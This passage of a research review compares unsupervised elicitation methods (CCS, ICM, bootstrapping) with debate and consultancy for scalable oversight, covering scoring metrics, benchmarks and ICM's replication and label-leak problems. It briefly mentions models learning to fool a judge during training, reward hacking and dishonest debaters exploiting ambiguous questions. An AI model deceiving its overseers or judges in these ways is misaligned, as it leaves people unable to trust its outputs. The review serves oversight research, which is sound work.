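# Unsupervised Elicitation and Debate Compared on the Same Tasks: The Evidence and How to Test Them Fairly

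## The methods and the scores used to compare them

Unsupervised elicitation and debate are two ways to get correct answers from a language model when nobody can check those answers directly. Developers normally train a model with labels from people, who mark its outputs as right or wrong, or as better or worse, and training pushes the model towards the outputs they approved. This works only if those people can judge the outputs correctly. When they cannot follow the programs or proofs a model writes, their mistakes go into the training data, and the model can learn to produce work that only looks right.

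In unsupervised elicitation, the model labels answers as true or false using only its own predictions or internal activations (the numbers a network computes while it reads a text). In debate, two models argue before a judge (a person or a weaker model), who decides which answer is right. Researchers test both methods on benchmark questions with known answers. They withhold the correct labels, called golden labels, until the method has run, then use them to count its mistakes.

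### One solution and seven ways to mark it

GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems. In one of them, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the task is to find how many she sold altogether. The answer is 72. Suppose a model's solution is that half of 48 is 24, so Natalia sold 24 clips. The correct label for this solution is "false", because it omits the last step of adding April's 48 clips to May's 24.

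The simplest way to get a model to label a solution as true or false is zero-shot prompting, which means asking without showing it any worked examples. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gives the model the full problem and proposed solution, ends the prompt with "I think this Claim is", and checks whether the model continues with "True" or "False". The only human input is the wording of the prompt. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a finer-grained score, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two continuations, which measures how strongly the model favors "True" over "False".

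Research on both elicitation and debate usually measures improvement against zero-shot prompting, but the model being prompted differs. In elicitation research, it is the strong model itself, usually a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions. In debate research, it is the judge, which is typically weaker than the debaters and answers without their help.

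Unsupervised elicitation needs many items. For GSM8K, Wen and colleagues used 2,560 unlabelled training items, with several solutions to each problem, so a solution to Natalia's problem ending in 24 might appear alongside one ending in 72. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels that best predict one another according to the model and break no simple logical rule. People write the task description, choose the items and supply the rule, but do not label any solutions. For GSM8K, the rule is that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be true. ICM labels every item, and the researchers then put the labelled items in a prompt as examples or fine-tune the model on them (train it further). Either way, the model can mark solutions it has not seen.

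The idea goes back to Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They reasoned that truth satisfies logical rules that few other features inside a network are likely to satisfy. The answer to "Is 22+59=237?" cannot be both yes and no, so a representation of truth in the activations should give the two answers opposite scores. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), finds a direction in a model's activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite, confident scores. It leaves the model unchanged and produces a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations. Averaged over ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the better of two zero-shot baselines and 83.7% for a classifier trained on the same activations with ground-truth labels.

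CCS splits statements into two groups but does not determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both assignments on each test set and reported the higher accuracy, though they also describe how the true group could in principle be identified without labels. Canavan and colleagues likewise picked the favourable direction for their unsupervised probes. This choice takes only one bit of information per probe from the golden labels, but a method in real use would have to get that bit elsewhere.

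Consultancy adds a judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the judge sees a question with two possible answers, here 72 and 24, and one model, the consultant, argues for one of them over three rounds. The judge may ask questions along the way and sees the consultant's arguments but not its private reasoning. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters tell the consultant which answer to defend and run every question twice, once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. This imitates a bad case of training on human feedback, in which raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and reward persuasive arguments equally for both. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

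In assigned consultancy, a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, because half the consultants are told to defend the wrong answer. In open consultancy, the same judge scores whatever the consultant would have scored alone, which may be very good. Assigned consultancy is therefore an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. In both versions, human input is supposed to come from the judge, although their experiments use weaker models in place of people. Each consultancy produces a verdict on one question, and no model changes unless someone trains on the verdicts.

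In debate, the judge also hears from an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument until nobody has a good reply, rather than survey all the considerations about Alaska and Bali. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer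 could vary by setting.

They also intended debate as a training method. The agents would improve by playing against each other, and a user could afterwards take the opening answer and skip the argument. Kenton and colleagues (2024) instead prompted existing models to debate and measured how often the judge picked the right answer, as does much of the experimental work. This tests whether a debate informs a judge, but provides much less evidence about how a model changes when it is rewarded for winning over thousands of debates.

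On Natalia's problem, the experimenters would assign 72 to one debater and 24 to the other. The debater for 72 can point out that 24 leaves out April. The judge sees the problem, both answers and the transcript, and chooses between the answers. In proposer-critic debate, one model gives an answer, another assesses or attacks it, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. Unsupervised elicitation also labels solutions as right or wrong, so this version of debate is easier to compare with ICM. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree with the proposer if it finds no fault, whereas in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the critic earns more reward the more often the judge rejects the solution. Elasky and colleagues also use a version of open consultancy that matches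 their debates, in which the proposer writes and defends a solution without a critic.

Weak supervision means training a strong model on labels produced by a weaker one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) first fine-tune a small model on golden labels, as a stand-in for a human supervisor of limited ability. The small model then labels new items, and it may well mark Natalia's 24 as true. The strong model is then trained on these labels, errors included. The hope is that the strong model already has a good notion of correctness and that flawed labels are enough to draw it out. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, this training typically closed about half the performance gap on language tasks between the supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on golden labels. Adding a training term that favours confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%.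 Results were much poorer for reward modelling, which means predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. Wen and colleagues describe unsupervised elicitation as a special case of the same problem, in which one ignores the weak supervisor.

The last way to mark the solution is to train the strong model on the golden labels themselves, so that it sees Natalia's 24 labeled "false". This serves as a ceiling, an estimate of how well the model can do the task when the supervision is right. It isn't a competitor to the other methods, since anyone who had golden labels would not need those methods.

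### From labels and verdicts to scores

Accuracy is the share of items that a method marks correctly. It is easy to understand but can mislead badly when most items have the same golden label. For example, a proposer might write 100 solutions, 80 of them correct, and three judges might mark them.

| Judge | Correct, approved | Correct, rejected | Incorrect, approved | Incorrect, rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation |
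|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0.44 | 0 (by convention) |
| Tosses a coin | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.45 | 0 |
| Marks four in five of each kind rightly | 64 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The first judge has not read anything but is as accurate as the third, who catches 16 of the 20 errors. The first judge is also 30 points more accurate than the coin, though neither's judgments are based on any information about which solutions are correct.

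Macro-F1 is one remedy. It is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes, correct and incorrect. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items the judge put in the class that belong there) and recall (the share of items belonging in the class that the judge put there). The judge who approves everything gets an F1 of 0.89 on the correct class and zero on the incorrect one, so the macro-F1 is 0.44. Elasky and colleagues chose this score because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer, and a judge who defaults to one verdict could still get high accuracy.

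The Matthews correlation coefficient works on all four cells at once. Write $a$ for the number of correct solutions approved, $b$ for correct ones rejected, $c$ for incorrect ones approved and $d$ for incorrect ones rejected, in the same order as the table's columns. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1, when every mark is wrong, through 0 for guessing, to +1 for perfect marking. For the third judge, the numerator is 64 × 16 − 16 × 4 = 960 and the denominator is about 1,866, which gives 0.51. For the judge who approves everything, both are zero, so the fraction is undefined. People set it to 0 by convention, which fits because such verdicts carry no information. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the coefficient because it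 is high only when a classifier does well in all four cells. Kenton and colleagues (2026) track it during training and take a falling value as the sign that the model has learned to fool the judge.

How much this matters depends on the format. If each question comes with one right and one wrong answer in random order, a judge with a fixed habit scores about 50%, and accuracy is a good measure. In proposer-critic debate, the share of correct solutions depends on how good the proposer is, so it varies between pairs of models. Accuracy figures from two such studies can differ for that reason alone.

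AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires a score for each item instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. If two correct solutions score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. A method that gives every solution the same score gets 0.5, whatever the share of correct ones.

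Canavan and colleagues use AUROC for elicitation, which already gives every item a truth score. AUROC ignores the cut-off between "true" and "false", so it can hide a badly placed one. Subtracting 0.5 from each of those four scores leaves AUROC at 0.75, but a rule that approves anything above 0.5 then rejects everything. Burns and colleagues found in 2022 that the cut-off matters in practice. Moving it so that zero-shot predictions split evenly between the two answers raised accuracy by about 5 points on average. Their datasets had balanced labels, so an even split was the right target. It would be the wrong target for a set in which 80 of 100 solutions are correct.

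Performance gap recovered (PGR) puts a method's result on a scale between a floor and a ceiling:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

If the floor is 60% accuracy, the ceiling is 90% and a method reaches 75%, the method has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the method did no better than the floor, and a PGR of 1 means it matched the ceiling. PGR is negative if a method scores below the floor and exceeds 1 if it scores above the ceiling.

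Burns and colleagues introduced PGR in their 2023 work on weak supervision, with the weak supervisor's performance as the floor and the performance of the strong model trained on golden labels as the ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same definition. Kenton and colleagues reported a PGR of 45% for debate training in 2026, but their floor is a strong model trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and their ceiling is the same model trained on rewards for true answers. Their figure therefore measures something different from a PGR of 45% in weak supervision.

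That 45% comes from peak accuracies of 72.6% for the floor, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the ceiling. Debate closed nearly half the gap, but Kenton and colleagues stress that this is a gain of about two percentage points. The gap is so narrow that a one-point error in the debate-trained model's accuracy would change PGR by about 0.2. A PGR is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without the floor and ceiling accuracies.

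### Three benchmarks that recur

To build the reading comprehension dataset *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to read whole texts, averaging about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), and write four-option questions about them. Most of the texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, largely science fiction. About half of the 6,737 questions form a hard subset, made up of those that most people got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the text. Readers with unlimited time reached 93.5% accuracy by majority vote, and 89.1% on the hard subset. Debate experiments usually cut the options to one right and one wrong answer. They often use the hidden-text condition, in which the debaters can read the story but the judge sees only the passages they quote, so the judge's handicap is missing information rather than a lack of skill.

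GSM8K, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), contains 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% have serious errors. A bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. A judge can see the entire problem, so the only handicap a judge can have is weaker reasoning.

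"Accuracy on GSM8K" can refer to accuracy on any of several tasks. Wen and colleagues ask for a true or false mark on one written solution. Their golden label depends on the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, and another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared the steps with the reference solution. When Cobbe and colleagues trained their checking models, they labelled solutions by the final answer alone, and noted that this counts some flawed reasoning as correct. They would label a solution true if it reached the correct answer, 72, through two errors that cancel out, whereas Wen and colleagues would label it false. Kenton and colleagues in 2024 had the judge choose between two short computer programs, only one of which output the reference answer.

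*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. The questions target things that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest model tested in the paper answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Each question has true and false reference answers, which experimenters turn into statements for a model to label true or false, or pairs for it to choose from. A model trained on human text has seen the misconceptions many times, and they may be about as consistent with each other as the facts are. This makes TruthfulQA an especially relevant test for any method that relies on a model's own judgment of what is coherent.

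The labels in TruthfulQA are less reliable than those in GSM8K. Lin and colleagues had two outside researchers try the questions, and the results suggested disagreement with 6 to 7% of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect this was partly because the researchers rushed. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues read 12 TruthfulQA debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, and found that in six the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had exploited the ambiguity. If two methods both score above 90% on TruthfulQA, a difference of two or three points between them could easily come from questionable labels.

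## Unsupervised elicitation on mathematics and truthfulness questions

CCS and ICM both assume that a language model can already distinguish true statements from false ones, and that the correct labels for a dataset fit together better than any wrong ones. Wen and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. ICM came within about a point of training on golden labels, while CCS did far worse. Other researchers then found that much simpler methods do nearly as well as ICM on the same data, which makes ICM's result less surprising.

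### How CCS finds a direction

CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Burns and colleagues run the model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each. The activations differ partly because one text is true and the other false, and partly because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the second difference, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".

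A probe then converts each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true. Call these numbers $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p^+, p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

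The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is zero when at least one of them is 0. Either term alone can be minimized by a useless probe. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text has no consistency loss, and one that outputs 0 for every text has no confidence loss. With both terms, the loss is 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, 1 for 0 and 0, and only 0.05 for a sensible pair like 0.9 and 0.2. The loss is zero whether the pair is 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, so CCS cannot determine which of its two groups is the true one.

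The best argument for reading activations is that a model's output may be unreliable even when its internal representation is good. Burns and colleagues tested this by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This cut UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

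It is less clear that the loss itself explains this success. Burns and colleagues noticed that principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most, often finds a truth direction too once the activations are normalised. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, suggest that much of the success comes from the contrast pairs and that the consistency term may not matter much.

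### How ICM chooses labels

ICM assigns a score to a whole set of labels and searches for a set that scores well. The main part of the score is mutual predictability. To compute it, Wen and colleagues take one statement, put all the other statements in a prompt with their current labels, and read off the probability that the model gives to the current label of the statement they took out. They repeat this for every statement and add up the logarithms:

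$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the labelled set, $x_i$ is a statement, $y_i$ is its label and $\theta$ is the model. The sum is high when the model can infer each label from the rest, as it should if all the labels follow one concept the model knows.

Unfortunately, labels are also easy to infer from each other if they are all "True". Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty $\mathcal{I}(D)$, which counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other. When the task is to compare two responses, for example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. The combined score is

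$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50. Wen and colleagues lower it to 20 or 30 if the search keeps rejecting labels, a decision that requires no golden labels.

They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
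4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 must get opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4. The table shows the score for some possible labellings. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity each label in a row has the same probability given the other three.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | Mutual predictability | Penalty | $U(D)$ with $\alpha = 50$ |
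|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The correct labelling beats its exact opposite because the words "harmless" and "True" already mean something to the model. Unlike CCS, ICM therefore does not need anyone to choose which group is true. The labelling that marks both honesty and hacking tests as good does worst, since no single concept explains it.

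However, the all-"True" labelling gets the highest score of the four. It contains two contradictory pairs, and the penalty is 4 because the formula counts each pair in both orders. With $\alpha$ at 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score only as much as a 0.04 drop in mutual predictability, so contradictory labels that predict each other well can easily outscore consistent ones. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions in practice, so they added a step that repairs them directly.

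There are too many possible labellings of 2,560 statements to score them all, so ICM uses a search modelled on simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. The search begins by giving random labels to eight randomly chosen statements, because without examples to show it the task, the model labels almost at random. Starting with random or zero-shot labels for the whole dataset often leaves the search stuck with bad labels.

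Each step then picks a statement, which may already have a label, and assigns the label that is more probable under the model, given all the other labelled statements. Suppose statements 1 and 4 are labelled "True" so far, and the search picks statement 2. The model has seen that writing correct code is harmless, so it gives "True" the higher probability. Statements 1 and 2 now contradict each other. The repair step tries each consistent combination of labels for the two and keeps the one with the highest score, which in this case changes statement 1 to "False".

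The search compares the new score with the old one only after the repair. Otherwise, it would probably reject a correct label that clashed with several earlier mistakes. The search keeps any change that raises the score. It keeps a change that lowers the score with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in score and the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and falls during the search. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 21% chance at the thousandth.

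### ICM against golden labels, people and CCS

Wen and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. Alpaca is a set of user requests with two responses each, and the task is to decide which response is more helpful and harmless. ICM labelled 2,560 training items each for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and 2,048 for Alpaca. The test sets contained 2,971 items for GSM8K, 1,000 for TruthfulQA and 933 for Alpaca.

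The table gives accuracy in percent. For the last three columns, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on labels from GPT-4o (a commercial chat model), ICM, or the dataset itself.

| Task | Zero-shot | CCS | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels | Dataset labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) |

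On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM is 1.1 points below golden labels. Sampling error on 1,000 test items is about 0.9 points at this level of accuracy, so "matches" is a fair description, although ICM is slightly lower on both. With zero-shot prompting as the floor, ICM's PGR is 0.96 on GSM8K and 0.97 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.63 and 0.09 for CCS. The match depends on model size. On TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter model, ICM did moderately worse than golden labels.

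The Alpaca result means something different, because 65.5% is not a ceiling. A single crowdworker labeled each training item, whereas each test label is the majority vote of four people. ICM beat the noisy human training labels by 2.5 points, but better human labels might well have beaten ICM.

Wen and colleagues also looked for a task at which models are much better than people, since unsupervised elicitation is meant for such tasks. They used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be by the man. Five annotators reached 60% accuracy on a sample of 100 test items. ICM and golden labels both reached about 80%, while prompts containing the annotators' labels did not elicit the model's full ability. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to supervision beyond human ability, but the task has an objective answer that the researchers knew,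 and there is no obvious reason for a model to have absorbed a popular wrong answer to it.

Three ablations (experiments that change or remove one part of a method) help to explain the scores. One tested whether Llama simply tolerates bad labels, in which case any labels of roughly the right accuracy would do. Wen and colleagues made sets of labels with the same overall accuracy as ICM's but with random errors. Prompts with ICM's labels did substantially better on every benchmark. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task. If so, label accuracy is a poor guide to how useful labels will be for training, which would also matter when comparing ICM's labels with debate verdicts.

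In another ablation, Wen and colleagues started the search on TruthfulQA with eight wrong labels. Accuracy fell moderately, but the search did not collapse, because it can correct early labels. Removing the logical rule made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every item the same label. They concluded that mutual predictability is the most important part of ICM and that the rule mainly keeps the search from collapsing.

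### Simpler methods on the same data

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested that conclusion in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026). They used the same datasets and Llama models but left out the search for mutual predictability.

Their simplest method was to put a few examples in the prompt with labels chosen at random. Random labels contain no information about which statements are true, yet this method closed 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many golden labels, depending on the dataset. Four random examples added about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a point of prompting with golden labels. Much of a base model's errors on these tasks apparently come from failing to identify what kind of continuation the prompt calls for.

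On GSM8K, random labels in the prompt reached at most about 61%, while golden labels reached about 68%. To close the rest of the gap, Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping. The model labelled some items zero-shot, those labels went into a prompt with eight examples to label more items, and the new labels went into a prompt with 128 examples. After each round, the researchers made the labels consistent. For each GSM8K problem, they found the solution that the model scored as most likely to be true. If the model favoured "True" for it, they marked it and any other solutions with the same answer "True", and the rest "False".

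Bootstrapping with consistency closed 83–100% of the gap for prompting. With fine-tuning, it closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on golden labels. This is about as good as ICM's published results. Selecting only the model's most confident labels for the next round, which might have been another reason for ICM's success, made little difference after several rounds.

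The simple method also needs far less compute. Wen and colleagues report that ICM takes two to four steps per item. In each step the model has to reassess every item labelled so far, so the total work grows with the square of the number of items. For 256 items, ICM needs at least 33,000 runs of the model, most of them with long prompts. Shrivastava and colleagues found that this took hours with the larger Llama on four H200s, which are high-end AI chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM in their later stress tests, citing its similar accuracy and much lower compute requirements. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues note that ICM also does not work on long inputs, because many examples have to fit into one prompt. They have since developed a variant that uses fine-tuning instead of long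 prompts.

Mutual predictability may still matter. As Shrivastava and colleagues point out, the model in bootstrapping chooses each new label in light of earlier ones, which tends to make the labels predict each other even though the method doesn't optimise for that. They also found that fine-tuning on zero-shot labels with consistency enforced did almost as well as fine-tuning on golden labels on GSM8K and Alpaca, with no examples in the prompt. But they fine-tuned in stages, and the partly trained model labelled each new batch, so earlier labels still influenced later ones through the model's weights. When they fixed all the labels in advance, the results were significantly worse. The evidence suggests that some feedback from earlier labels to later ones matters, but that ICM's computationally intensive way of providing it is unnecessary on these datasets.

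Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain this with a theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of the probability that the model gives to all of them together, which is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Bootstrapping approximately maximises this quantity. ICM maximises a closely related one, in which every label depends on all the others instead of only on those before it. The model can describe a coherent set of answers briefly, so looking for coherence is like preferring simple explanations, with simplicity measured by the pretrained model.

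Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods of this kind, the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy comes from the prior closest to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best such prior available in practice. If so, the supervision comes from the pretraining data, and these methods should do well where the model's predictions match the truth and badly where they reflect something else, such as a popular misconception. The theory explains why several different procedures get similar scores, but it can't be used to determine in advance whether a model's predictions are good enough for a given task.

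### Can other researchers reproduce ICM?

Shrivastava and colleagues took their ICM scores from the original paper because they could not reproduce them. When they ran the official code, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the author-gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were correct, and other researchers described similar problems. Stopping the search when accuracy peaks would not be a legitimate fix, because finding the peak requires golden labels.

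One of Wen's co-authors, however, replicated the findings with separate code and a different base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. An outside group (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. On one benchmark, ICM agreed with human labels at least 81% of the time for all four base models tested. On questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, it raised the smaller Llama only from 52% to 60%. They also found that ICM labels rival human labels for training, but this result is harder to interpret because they describe fine-tuning chat models on the human labels and base models on the ICM labels.

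Together, the reports suggest that ICM can work but is fragile, and that anyone comparing it with debate should run ICM themselves and include bootstrapping as an alternative that needs less compute.

### What the scores depend on

The near-chance zero-shot scores make ICM look more impressive than it is. Wen and colleagues used a carefully optimised zero-shot prompt that makes a base model behave like an assistant, but Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompts in the official code ended with a stray space. Llama usually treats a space as the beginning of the next word, so after a loose space it mostly predicts a number. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and accuracy with random examples rather more. On the author-gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues' zero-shot score was about 75%, compared with about 65% in the original paper, and they are not sure what caused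 the discrepancy. Their score with golden labels was about 78%, which leaves only about three points for any elicitation method to gain.

A better floor for ICM is a prompt with randomly labelled examples. It takes almost no effort, uses no information about the truth, and removes the part of the gain that comes from showing the model what the task looks like. On GSM8K, this would raise the floor from 48% to 61% and cut ICM's apparent gain from 29 points to 16, part of which comes from fine-tuning.

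TruthfulQA has a more serious problem. Wen and colleagues describe their rule as forbidding two different answers to the same question from both being true. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the implemented rule depends on the golden labels, requiring ICM to give two answers the same label if their golden labels match and different labels if they don't. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host the national government, and the dataset includes London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as answers, all marked false. The rule requires all four to get the same label, so a model that recognises one as wrong also gets the other three right.

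The golden labels thus reveal how the answers to each question divide into groups, and ICM only has to work out which group is true. Because of this leak, the TruthfulQA score of 90.9% should not count as fully unsupervised. The leak might also explain part of ICM's nine-point lead over labels from GPT-4o, if GPT-4o judged each answer without knowing the groups. The size of the effect is uncertain, but Wen's ablation without the rule was only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, so most of the gain would probably remain without it. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the same rule for comparison, so their consistency results on TruthfulQA have the same flaw. The GSM8K rule has no such leak, since anyone can see whether two final answers differ.

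Contamination is another worry. GSM8K and TruthfulQA have been public since 2021, and Llama may have seen the answers in training. A model that remembers the answers could produce excellent labels with no supervision, and this would not carry over to a problem that nobody has solved. Wen and colleagues cannot inspect Llama's training data, but they offer four replies:

- Llama's zero-shot accuracy is close to chance.
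- They turned the benchmarks into true-or-false tasks, which differ from the original format.
- Other researchers found that training with random rewards raises the benchmark scores of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, but not those of Llama, which points to leaked data in Qwen only.
- ICM also worked on private data for training a chat assistant, which was not in the pretraining data of the model they used.

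A low zero-shot score is weak evidence against contamination. A few randomly labelled examples raise accuracy by 10 points or more, so the model may know the answers but not have understood the task. The change of format reduces the concern somewhat, but a model that remembers the answer is 72 can still mark a solution ending in 24 as wrong. The results on private data are the best evidence that ICM can work without contamination, but they do not show whether contamination raised the scores on GSM8K or TruthfulQA. The simplest way to find out would be to run ICM on problems written after the model's training ended.

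Wen and colleagues were suspicious of results so close to those from training on real labels. They repeated the experiments on several datasets and ran ICM on a copy of the data with the golden labels deleted. Deleting the labels rules out the algorithm accidentally training on them directly, but a rule computed from the labels before they were deleted could still carry information into the copy.

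The comparison with CCS is biased in the other direction. The accuracy of a CCS probe varies a lot with the network layer it reads. Wen and colleagues reported results for the most accurate layer on each benchmark and the more accurate of the two possible directions. The CCS scores of 67.0% and 63.0% are therefore upper limits on what CCS would have achieved there without labels, and ICM still scored higher. Canavan and colleagues also chose their layer by how well CCS did on GSM8K, but kept that layer for their other datasets.

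ICM may outperform CCS less because of coherence than because Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on ICM's labels, whereas a CCS probe leaves the model unchanged. Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe that uses ICM's idea of mutual predictability, and it performed about as well as CCS on several other datasets. Both probes often performed close to one trained with golden labels. In the forum discussion of the paper by Wen and colleagues, a commenter who mentored this follow-up work was at first excited by the ICM-style probe but later reported being "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing".

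Unsupervised labels have matched golden ones on training sets of about 2,000 to 2,500 items, but GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many. When Shrivastava and colleagues used all of them, about 30,000 items, accuracy from training on golden labels rose by about 10 points. Most of the simple unsupervised methods did not improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. They did not test ICM at this scale. Their explanation is that a large set of golden labels teaches the model something new, whereas unsupervised methods can only bring out what it already knows. If so, a ceiling based on 2,560 golden labels measures how well a method draws out existing knowledge, and a debate whose judge contributes new knowledge could in principle exceed it.

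## Debate and consultancy on reading comprehension with the text hidden from the judge

In the elicitation experiments on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the model assigning the labels could see the whole problem. The early evidence for debate comes mostly from hidden-text experiments, in which the debaters can read a story but the judge cannot. Researchers ran the main ones between 2022 and 2024 with models far weaker than today's, and debate research has since expanded to other formats, such as the proposer-critic debates of Elasky and colleagues. The scores are therefore out of date, but much of the case for debate still depends on them.

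### How a judge decides without the story

The *QuALITY* stories in these experiments are typically about 7,000 tokens long. One debater defends the correct answer, and the other defends the wrong answer that earlier readers found most tempting. The judge sees only the question, the two answers, and what the debaters write and quote.

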